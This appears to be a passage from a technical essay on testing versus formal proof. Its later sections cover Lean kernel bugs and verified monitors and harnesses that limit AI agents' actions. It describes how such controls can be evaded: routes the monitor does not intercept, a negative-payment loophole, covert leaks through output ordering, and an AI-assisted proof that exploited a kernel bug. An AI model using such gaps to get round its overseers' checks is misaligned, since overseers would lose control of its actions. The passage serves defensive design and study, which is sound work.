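Tests can also check the parts of an agent that involve judgement, such as whether it picks sensible hotels, without anyone having to define "sensible" in logic. If travellers review 300 randomly chosen bookings and find every hotel sensible, the rule of three puts the rate of bad choices below 1% for similar trips, with 95% confidence.

Tests run on the real machine, with its actual timing and faults, while a proof uses a human-written mathematical model of the machine, which may contain mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the RISC-V model that their own proof relied on. Tests also show whether a program works with other people's software. In Philipp's Ada/SPARK project, a failed connection to OpenSSH revealed a mistake that no proof obligation covered.

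People usually measure speed rather than prove it. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written by AI models, uses Lean proofs to establish that its hand-tuned assembly code computes the right results and takes the same time whatever the secret is. The developers then compare its speed with that of other libraries on an AMD and an Apple processor. They can try very aggressive optimisations because the proofs would expose a wrong result, but only the benchmarks show whether an optimisation was worth making. The proofs cover six processor families, whereas the speed measurements are evidence mainly about the two chips used.

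Finally, tests provide evidence almost immediately. The first test may find a bug within seconds, and a tester who stops halfway still has the results so far, whereas half a proof doesn't guarantee that the theorem is true. Category Labs, the company that develops the Monad blockchain, reports that AI agents often take days to complete its proofs, and sometimes spend days trying to prove a property that is false.

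### Looking for a counterexample first

Category Labs found that agents stuck trying to prove a false property often produce a counterexample immediately when its engineers explicitly ask for one. Using a specification this way takes less work than a proof.

The company's main example concerns transaction fees. Monad accepts transactions before it executes them, using account balances that are a few blocks out of date. To make sure everyone can still pay, it reserves up to 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. In July 2025 the engineers proved in Rocq that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The proof took four person-weeks, but it covered a model of the design, because the code didn't exist yet.

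The code they wrote later had a bug. Monad executes transactions in parallel by guessing balances and redoing any work that depended on a wrong guess. The new code read a guessed balance without recording the dependency. One computer on Monad's test network then crashed on a transaction whose sender couldn't pay the fee. The others kept running because the bug appears only when parallel transactions overlap in a certain way. The engineers fixed it long before the public launch.

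In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the bug when given the faulty code and the design document. It was then given a formal specification of the faulty function and asked to sketch a proof, and it produced a bogus one. It found the bug when asked to look for a counterexample to the specification.

This evidence comes from one bug and a handful of trials, which don't separate the effect of the specification from the effect of asking for a counterexample. Newer models may also need less help. Claude Opus 4.6 found another design bug only while attempting a proof, while Opus 4.8 found the same bug by ordinary review, although the company can't rule out that Opus 4.8 was trained on earlier discussions of it. Whatever the model, it still makes sense to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, because the search takes little time and, if it succeeds, saves days of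 trying to prove something false.

### Testing the model and what lies beneath it

A proof about a model of a program applies to the real program only if the two match. Differential testing can check this by running both on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Andrews and Zhang had agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The copies had to reproduce details such as C's unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around to 0 when a number gets too large. Before anyone tried to prove anything about a copy, the agents compared its outputs with the real Python's on tens of thousands of inputs.

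The tests and the proofs catch different mistakes. The tests compare the copy with the original, so they may show where the two differ. If the copy reproduces a bug in the original, both give the same wrong answer and the test passes, but a proof that the function behaves properly fails. By November 2026, a second agent had reviewed and accepted the work on 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The project had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

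Anthropic and Theorem also tested a specification in this way. They built an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. To check whether the interpreter behaves like Python, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both it and CPython. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET describes the roughly 850 mismatches as known edge cases.

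A verified program can serve as the standard for testing an unverified one. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker, proved sound, for the proofs that accompany eBPF programs in Linux. Its developers fuzzed it alongside an unverified checker on about 64 million altered proofs. Whenever Keel rejected a step that the unverified checker accepted, either that checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification, and the developers read each case to find out which.

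Keel itself never crashed, hung or leaked memory in 64 million fuzzing runs. By the rule of three, this suggests a failure rate below about one in 20 million, though only for proofs altered in the same way. The developers had already proved that Keel would not fail in these ways on any input, but the proof assumed that a real compiler and real memory behave as the model describes. The fuzzing tested that assumption. Fuzzing can also find bugs in other software that a proof relies on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

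A formal model can be useful before anyone has finished a proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recommend using such models as references for fuzzing and for checking that new versions of a program still behave like old ones. Fuzzing with the harnesses that Lim and colleagues wrote for future proofs has already found new bugs in the libraries.

| Question | Method | Reason |
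|---|---|---|
| Does a fixed rule, such as a spending limit, hold even against an attacker? | Proof | An attacker will look for the inputs that the tests missed |
| Does a function of one 32-bit number always give the right answer? | A test of every input | It takes minutes and leaves no input out |
| How often does an agent choose a bad hotel? | Tests on randomly chosen real trips | People can judge a hotel without a formal definition, and 3/n bounds the rate |
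| Is the failure rate below one in a billion? | Proof, plus tests of its assumptions; tests alone only if each run is very short and real use is well understood | Slow programs would need centuries of testing |
| Does the program work with real hardware and other people's software? | Tests on the real systems | A proof covers only what its model includes |
| Is the program fast enough? | Benchmarks | Speed depends on the particular machine |
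| Is a newly written property true of the code? | A search for counterexamples, then a proof | A counterexample can save days of work on a false theorem |
| Does a formal model match an existing program? | Differential testing, then a proof of equivalence where possible | Tests find most copying mistakes quickly |
| Is an early design, whose rules change every week, any good? | Tests | Nobody yet knows what to specify |

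## What can still go wrong after a proof has been checked?

A kernel confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. People still have to check whether it is the theorem they wanted, whether it covers everything that matters to them, and whether the real program behaves like the one in the proof. The kernel can also have bugs.

### True theorems that prove the wrong thing

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem allows zeros, which makes it false, so nobody could have proved it. But if a misstated theorem is true, someone could prove it without noticing that it isn't the theorem they intended.

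In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers is about Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive, but it isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but readers who see Lean code next to a paper may assume that it does.

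Finding out what a theorem means can require a lot of reading. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every finite group that doesn't break down into smaller ones. The statement takes only a few lines, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Many of these define the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition got one of the groups wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rule that only forbids things, such as a spending limit, because a mistake that weakens the rule makes it easier to prove that an agent obeys it.

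AI systems that translate ordinary language into logic often make this kind of mistake. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from FaithformBench, a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues. An AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem applies to nothing, and Lean accepts a proof of it. All the specialised translators tested in FaithformBench silently changed statements like this, and those best at translating correct statements did so most often. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

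*NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes a related complaint about OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up. It argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, and so can't confirm the written argument. The Lean theorem may still be correct, since a Lean proof doesn't depend on the English text. Such a mismatch is less of a problem for someone who buys verified software, because the buyer needs only the theorem.

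However, the buyer still has to translate a rule from English into logic. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. This worst-case result rules out a translator that is right about every text, but it doesn't show that a short rule about a budget is hard to translate.

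A simple way to catch a wrong definition is to prove small facts about it. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny defines "prime" but leaves out the condition that a prime number is at least 2. Lean then accepts a proof that 1 is prime, and so does a second checker. An engineer who tried to prove that 7 is prime and 1 isn't would find the mistake within minutes.

### What the specification leaves out

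A specification can be correct in everything it states and still omit something important. Chlipala gives the example of a company's email server in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. When an employee asks for a list of messages, the server must return the right ones, but the specification allows any order. This lets the server return messages quickly, in the order they are stored on disk. But it also lets the server base the order on the contents of the boss's inbox. Nineteen messages have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible orders, so a single list could encode a 16-digit card number from the boss's mail while the server still met its specification and the proof remained valid.

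To see why the proof misses this, take two states of the server, s and t, that differ only in the boss's inbox. The specification has the form

for every state s: answer(s) is in allowed(s),

where allowed(s) contains every ordering of the employee's messages. Since the employee's messages are the same in both states, allowed(s) = allowed(t). The server could return one ordering in s and another in t, and each answer would pass.

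The leak shows up only when someone compares the two answers, as the information-flow rule for secrets requires. Computer scientists call that rule noninterference. For the email server, it means that

if s and t differ only in the boss's inbox, then answer(s) = answer(t).

The server can meet this requirement by always sorting messages by arrival time, because the order then depends only on the employee's own mail.

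Even then, the server might take longer to answer when the boss has more mail. The employee would get the same list either way but could learn something from the delay. To rule this out, the specification has to include the time of the answer in what the employee observes. Chlipala then describes a third leak. The list and the total time are the same, but the server writes to memory on a different schedule, and a spy who rents space on the same cloud machine can detect this. Noninterference covers only the observations included in its definition, and engineers learn about new ones from attacks, such as the Spectre and Meltdown attacks on processors.

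Chlipala's specification for a compiler that serves several customers has to allow many translations of the same program, so that the compiler can use new optimisations. He suggests that people define a menu of deterministic behaviours, each safe on its own, and let the system choose one using only information that needn't stay secret. After this single choice, the system's behaviour is fixed. One of his projects uses a similar approach to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks. The method still depends on people designing the menu well.

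Specifications can also omit ordinary requirements. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes such a gap in IronFleet, a verified library that keeps several servers in agreement. Clients send a request again if they get no reply, so the servers have to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off duplicate detection, and the program still passed verification. In a payment system, the same change could make the bank pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because the application could handle duplicates itself, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

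The researchers' remedy is negative testing, which means deliberately damaging a program and checking that the proof then fails. Their tool switches off random pieces of code. After an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it changed, the tool found a version of IronFleet that accepted duplicates and still passed verification. A damaged program that passes points to behaviour that the specification doesn't require, and a person then has to decide whether the specification should require it.

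### Code outside the proof

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the library in April 2026. The author had Claude attack the library over a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on finding bugs in verified code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, completing almost 106 million runs.

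The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but Claude reported two bugs outside it. The archive reader, which had no proofs, used the file sizes written in the archive without checking them. A tiny archive that listed an enormous file size made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to a small number, so the program got a tiny block of memory and could write past its end. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. No theorem about lean-zip could have exposed it, because in Lean's logic an array of bytes is a list, with no memory to reserve.

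Fonseca and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2017, when they spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems. Besides IronFleet, they examined Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several servers and are supposed to work even when messages arrive late or, in some cases, servers crash. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
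|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol (the rules by which servers agree) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer (code that connects the protocol to the network and disk) | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the program sent messages over UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi discarded its old backup before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, a verified function in Verdi called itself once for every entry a slow server had missed, and it ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was still correct, because functions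 in Rocq's logic have no memory limit.

The empty row in the table is good evidence for verification. These protocols are hard to program, and a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The total numbers of bugs aren't comparable, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. The proportions in the table are also rough, because it covers only three research prototypes. But an earlier study by Yang and colleagues had a similar result. They tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs. Eleven of these were in the verified compiler CompCert, in parts that its proof didn't cover.

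One remedy is to verify more of the system. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three, and the researchers found no shim-layer bugs in it. The other is to test the boundary, which is often only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that runs the shim layer without the verified code while duplicating messages, reordering them and interrupting disk writes. Together with tests of the specifications and tools, it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The researchers designed it after finding those bugs, so this figure doesn't show how well it would find unknown ones.

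A proof can also be about a model that doesn't accurately describe the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that the SysMoBench team asked Claude to model how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the protocol, which passed every automatic check but didn't describe Etcd's code. Models written by various leading AI systems scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a conventional translation program to produce the model, because fixing a mistake in one of its rules corrects every translation that used the rule.

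### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance, which Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. According to de Moura, the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove. Every statement follows from False, so the bug made it possible to "prove" anything. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

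The bug was in how the kernel handled nested data types, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these definitions into a simpler form before checking them. If part of the original definition didn't appear in the simpler form, the kernel never checked that part and could accept a meaningless expression. The error was in the program that implements Lean's logic, not in the logic itself.

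An honest author was very unlikely to trigger the bug, because Lean normally checks definitions before it passes them to the kernel, and this earlier check catches the error. Exploiting the bug took a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand. A kernel that checks proofs from strangers therefore has to reject every bad definition itself.

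Other checkers didn't all catch the false proof. Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release note that comparator, the tool it recommends for untrusted proofs, didn't stop the proof on its own. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. The independent checker nanoda didn't have that bug, and its current version rejected the proof. A week-old version accepted it because of an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had just fixed. The proof was tailored to both bugs, since the expression that Lean's kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda misjudged. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

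A second checker helps, but less than it would if the two checkers failed independently. An accidental mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger bugs in both checkers, but an attacker can look for one bug in each and write a proof that exploits both. This takes more work than finding a single bug.

Paulson wrote his criticism of stored proofs two days before de Moura published these details, and took the incident as support for it. But de Moura also reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in security to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Selsam was deliberately searching for mistakes, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker has ever exposed a false published theorem. The search does show that nanoda would have stopped proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson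 recommends HOL Light and HOL4, which have much simpler logics, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

AI models have made kernel bugs easier to find. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) had repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so replaying the proof in a separate process was enough to defeat it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to, and he knows only of publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

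Lean's developers have since added the false proof to their public tests. In *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 checkers reject the proof, while an official kernel from before the fix still accepts it. Lean's new command `lake check --paranoid` replays a project in four additional checkers. De Moura explains that the command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

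Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof for con-leche, one of the four. That is slightly circular, though other checkers can replay the proof. A flaw in Lean's logic itself is much less likely. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate a close relative of that logic into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, so a contradiction in the logic would also produce one in that set theory.

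The software that reports a kernel's verdict can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in one of Lean's basic text functions that made a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear with blue check marks, although the kernel was sound. IronFleet's developers had packaged its solver with incompatible libraries, so the solver crashed every time. The build tool missed the crashes because it stopped reading the verifier's output at a message that reported zero errors, before a second message that reported the crash. It therefore approved every program, including one that asserted something false. Developers can catch this kind of failure by occasionally giving the tool a false statement and checking that it reports an error.

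### Placeholders and added axioms

People who write long proofs often leave gaps to fill in later. In Lean, they mark a gap with the word `sorry`, and Lean accepts the missing step as if it had been proved. They can also add their own axioms. Both have legitimate uses, but they also let an author, or an AI agent like the ones in Philipp's Ada/SPARK project, finish a proof without proving every step.

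Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including any placeholder. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, another lets people treat equivalent objects as the same, and the third, the axiom of choice, provides an element of any nonempty collection. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

Sonny wrote six flawed Lean files and ran the same checks on each. All six compile, and five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5:

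| Flaw | List of axioms | Replay in leanchecker (official kernel) | Replay in nanoda, standard axioms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An added axiom that 2 + 2 = 5 | shows the axiom | accepts | rejects |
| A placeholder instead of a proof | shows the placeholder | accepts | rejects |
| A debugging option that turns off the kernel's check | empty | rejects | fails |
| A number system that contains only 0 | one standard axiom | accepts | accepts |
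| A plus sign with a different meaning | empty | accepts | accepts |
| A definition of "prime" that includes 1 | one standard axiom | accepts | accepts |

The official kernel accepts the first two files because their proofs follow from the axioms they use. A receiver who relies on replay alone therefore has to specify which axioms the checker may accept. Listing the axioms isn't enough either, because the file that turned off the kernel's check has an empty list. In the last three files, the proofs are correct, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem. For instance, in a number system that contains only 0, the numerals 2, 4 and 5 are all names for 0, so 2 + 2 equals 5.

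The list of axioms also leaves out the theorem's own assumptions. It wouldn't include the impossible condition 3ˣ = 5 or the assumption of a fresh disk that made the xv6 team's theorem about crashes empty.

The list of axioms a proof uses can change even if the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows a one-line theorem that uses two standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, because the newer version proves a background fact differently. Receivers should therefore compare the list with a set of permitted axioms instead of expecting it to stay exactly the same.

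### An audit in four steps

Buzzard recommends asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. Artificial Wasteland, a small website, put these and two further questions from his post, about axioms and a second kernel, to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. For software, an audit should also test the specification on examples:

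1. **Read the statement and every definition it uses.** The receiver should write the statement, or at least rewrite it in plain words without looking at the author's description. Each assumption should be one that the real system can satisfy. An AI model can help but shouldn't have the last word. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.
2. **List the axioms.** Any placeholder means that the proof is unfinished. An axiom outside the standard three is an assumption about the world or about other software, and someone has to justify it separately.
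3. **Replay the proof in a second checker.** The checker should be up to date, have a different author from the first, and accept only permitted axioms. It should run separately from any code that came with the proof.
4. **Test the specification on known good and bad cases.** It should allow behaviour that is clearly right and forbid behaviour that is clearly wrong. Engineers can also damage the program on purpose, to see whether the proof fails.

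An auditor can do the fourth step without knowing how the proof works. For example, the round-trip theorem for lean-zip, taken alone, would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. An auditor who tried this case would learn that the theorem doesn't require the data to get smaller.

Even a theorem as simple as the spending limit from the first example needs an audit. The theorem was that the recorded total never exceeds the limit L, whatever amounts the agent requests. Suppose the limit is 2,000 euros and the agent requests a payment of −2,000 euros, then one of 4,000. The first request passes the check and lowers the total to −2,000. The second raises it to exactly 2,000, so it passes too. If the bank ignores the negative payment, 4,000 euros leave the account. The theorem is still true, because the recorded total never went above 2,000.

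An auditor who listed "4,000 euros leave the account" as a forbidden outcome would find that the specification allows it. An automated search that kept every program with a valid proof could also find this gap, and would keep the result. To close the gap, the software must refuse negative amounts, and the specification must limit the money that leaves the account rather than the program's own record of it.

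Reading the Lean version might not reveal the problem. If it declared the amounts as natural numbers, the model would exclude negative payments and the theorem would look complete. The auditor would then have to check that the real software rejects negative numbers before they reach the verified code. It also helps to consider a payment that should go through, such as 100 euros when nothing has been spent yet. A program that refuses every payment also satisfies the theorem, so the specification needs a second rule requiring the software to send every valid payment that fits within the limit.

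## What can be proved about the software around an AI model?

The proof of the spending limit relied on no assumptions about the AI model that requested the payments. Engineers can prove other rules about a harness in the same way. They allow for any output from the model, including whatever an attacker wants, and prove that the harness still follows the rule.

### A theorem that covers every model

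Suppose the harness is in state h, the model outputs o, and a tool such as a bank's payment service responds with r. The harness then moves to a new state, step(h, o, r). If I is the rule, the theorem has the form

for every n, all outputs o₁, …, oₙ and all permitted responses r₁, …, rₙ: I(hₙ).

By induction, it is enough to prove I(h₀) and

I(h) → I(step(h, o, r)) for every state h, every output o and every permitted response r.

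A tool's response is permitted if it fits the engineers' description of the tool, which might include the assumption that the bank never charges more than the requested amount. The model's outputs are unrestricted. A model can base each output on everything it has seen so far, but any run still produces some list of outputs, and the theorem covers every list. The proof therefore stays valid when a newer model replaces the old one.

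*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) contains a machine-checked theorem of this kind. A monitor checks a list of proposed actions and allows only some of them. For every finite list, the allowed actions satisfy the contract, even if an attacker controls the model. This result depends on the contract, the monitor and the software that intercepts the agent's actions. If the agent could reach the bank by a route that the software doesn't intercept, the theorem would still be true but wouldn't protect the account.

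### Rules that fit, and rules that don't

A harness that works by refusing actions can enforce a rule only if every violation shows up at a definite point in the run. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2000 result by Fred Schneider for this. Budgets and permissions meet this condition, as do rules about where data may go, the order of steps, and which changes the harness can undo.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that Amazon researchers wrote in Lean, so its theorems are about checks in the code that runs. At start-up, L3M turns the permissions a person granted into "capability tokens". Any tool that touches files, the network or other programs needs the matching token, and the build rejects code that tries to forge one.

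Tracking data flow takes more bookkeeping. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, for agents that run commands on a computer. In one example, an agent may read a company's sensitive inventory but not upload it. The agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report file, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second.

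To do this, it gives each file f a label σ(f), such as Public or Sensitive, and keeps a label T for everything the agent itself has read. Leaving out the labels for folders, the main rules are:

- Copying a to b sets σ(b) to σ(a).
- Reading f raises T to the higher of T and σ(f).
- Writing to f raises σ(f) to the higher of σ(f) and T.
- Uploading f requires both T and σ(f) to be Public.

Each copy passes the label on, so the same four rules cover a secret that moves through any number of temporary files. A policy author can also state an invariant, such as "the agent never takes in data labelled Secret", and prove in Lean that the policy preserves it over action sequences of any length.

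| Kind of rule | Example | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (L3M) | An agent and all the agents below it can't spend more than its budget | The theorem covers one batch of loans between agents; later loans need a further invariant |
| Permissions (L3M) | A new agent never has more permissions than the agent that created it | Whoever later changes its permissions sets a new bound |
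| Data flow (Tether) | The agent never takes in secret data | The monitor must recognise every transfer of data |
| Order of steps (Proof-Carrying Contracts) | A travel agency gets its fee only after the trip is booked and the visa granted | The records must match the real bookings |
| Reversibility (L3M) | The harness can restore a file to what it was before an edit | The storage system must return the bytes it saved, and nothing can recall data already sent |

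A theorem of this form covers every model, including one that outputs nothing, so it can't guarantee that an agent is helpful. It can't guarantee truthfulness or harmlessness either, because those depend on facts that the harness doesn't have. Eisenach and colleagues state that their theorems limit what a tool call can do, but don't establish that the model should have made the call or that a program it repaired now works. They prove properties of individual checks and argue informally that the checks work together, but they have no single theorem about a whole session.

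Avni, Dolev and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (2026). They want AI systems to return a machine-checkable proof with each answer, and demonstrate this for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. Their method requires a rule that a program can decide, so they exclude free-form prose.

A contract can still include a judgement if the parties agree on who makes it. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract, an AI model with a fixed prompt rates hotels, and the agent may book only those rated at least 7 out of 10. The proof then shows that the agent respected the recorded rating, but not that the hotel is good. A hotel could write its description to win a high score.

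### Who supplies the proof, and when

The most direct design is to prove each action permissible just before it runs. Rashie (2026) proposes this for financial agents in *Type-Checked Compliance* and calls it the Lean-Agent Protocol. Compliance officers write rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the day's available capital. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, translates the rules into Lean in advance. When the agent proposes a trade, other software generates a statement that the trade obeys the rules. If Lean proves the statement, the trade goes ahead. Otherwise, the software blocks it.

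Rashie promises decisions within microseconds, but the figure of 5 microseconds comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules. Those tests measured how long a Lean program takes to evaluate an access request, not how long it takes to prove that a trade is permissible. Translating the rules in advance saves time, but nobody can prove anything about a particular trade before the agent proposes it. Comparing a few numbers should still be fast. Rashie gives no test results, only a plan that begins with a trial in which the system judges trades without blocking them.

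Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the protocol also lacks an argument connecting the approved actions to every state the system may pass through. Two trades checked at the same time against the same figure for available capital could both pass, like the sub-agents in Khan's budget experiment.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does its main check before the agent starts. It represents a task as a graph of steps. An AI model annotates each step with preconditions, which must hold before the step runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterward. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish every precondition. In one faulty workflow, a step that verified a software repair needed details from an earlier step but ran without access to the conversation.

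The proof assumes that the model can do a step correctly whenever the step's preconditions hold. A hijacked model could break that assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover untrusted models. The method finds badly designed workflows, but it doesn't protect against attacks. After a run, a further layer uses Lean, ordinary programs and an AI judge to find the step that failed.

Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed it, on each of two benchmarks and with five AI models. On 50 hard software repairs, the passing workflows solved 58.3% of the problems and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the scores were 36.6% and 27.5%. Three workflows per group is a small sample, and the passing workflows for the software task also tended to have better retry rules, so they may have done better for several reasons. Even so, a check that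 predicts which workflows do better is useful before anyone pays to run them.

Another proposal attaches a short cryptographic proof to each action. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* explains how to turn a policy into an equation. An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose that a payment of a must raise the total from s to t, and that the payee p must be the hotel (number A) or the consulate (number B). The policy

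t = s + a and (p = A or p = B)

becomes

(t − s − a)² + (p − A)² × (p − B)² = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is 0 only if both terms are 0. The second term is 0 only if p equals A or B, so the equation is false for a payment to anyone else. A limit such as t ≤ 2,000 becomes a term that is 0 if the limit holds and 1 otherwise.

The certificate identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the settings of the proof system. Its cryptographic proof shows that some private data w, together with the public data, satisfies the equation. As with a zkVM, the receiver can check this without seeing w or rerunning the computation. The proof doesn't show that w is accurate, so if w contains a bank balance, the policy has to require the bank's signature on it, or the agent could invent a balance that fits. A rule about totals also needs someone to keep the current total and reject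 certificates based on an old one. The proposal doesn't measure how much computation it takes to produce certificates, leaving that to future work.

In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent finds the proof. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then makes the call.

| Design | What the proof covers | What it assumes about the model | Measurements |
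|---|---|---|---|
| Lean-Agent Protocol | One proposed action obeys the translated rules | Nothing when checking an action, but an AI model translates the rules | None of its own; the 5 microseconds come from another system |
| Lean4Agent | Earlier steps establish what each later step needs | It can do each step correctly | 58.3% against 43.5% on software repairs; 36.6% against 27.5% on questions about papers |
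| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The contract holds throughout, for any requests and proofs | Nothing, if it can act only through the Airlock | None yet for speed or completed tasks |
| Cryptographic certificates | One action satisfies one policy | Nothing | None yet for the cost of proving |
| Tether | The policy preserves its invariants over any sequence of actions | Nothing | Blocks all attacks within its scope; false alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs |

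### One hotel booking, step by step

The travel contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment. Commitments stay within 2,000 euros including fees, only the consulate receives the passport, and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. The family that wants the trip can't inspect the travel agency's agent. Before the work starts, the Airlock takes custody of the passport and of a 300-euro fee for the agency. A booking then goes as follows:

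1. The Airlock publishes a view v, the part of the current state that the agent may see. It shows that the agent has spent nothing and that Hotel Aurora has a rating of 8. It hides the contents of the passport.
2. The agent asks to book Hotel Aurora for the first night for up to 900 euros. It sends a Lean proof with the request and names the view on which the proof relies.
3. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the proof must establish, from the contract, the view and a description of the booking tool.
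4. The proof checker accepts the proof, and the Airlock makes exactly the booking requested. The approval is good for one call.
5. The Airlock reads the new state, records it in a log that both parties can read, and reports that the agent has committed 900 euros.

Step 3 uses the notation from the spending-limit proof. C now stands for the contract's clauses and i for the requested booking, and the states s′ that D(i, s, s′) allows include those partway through it. Ignoring delays, the agent has to prove that for every active state s that satisfies C and matches v:

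some s′ exists with D(i, s, s′), and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

The agent must cover every state that matches the view because it can't see which one is real. Some s′ must also exist. Otherwise, if the description allowed no outcome at all, "every outcome satisfies C" would be vacuously true, and the Airlock would approve a call whose effects nobody had described. For Hotel Aurora, the tool caps the charge at the stated amount, fees included, so the statement reduces to 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000, 8 ≥ 7, and the fact that booking a room doesn't disclose the passport.

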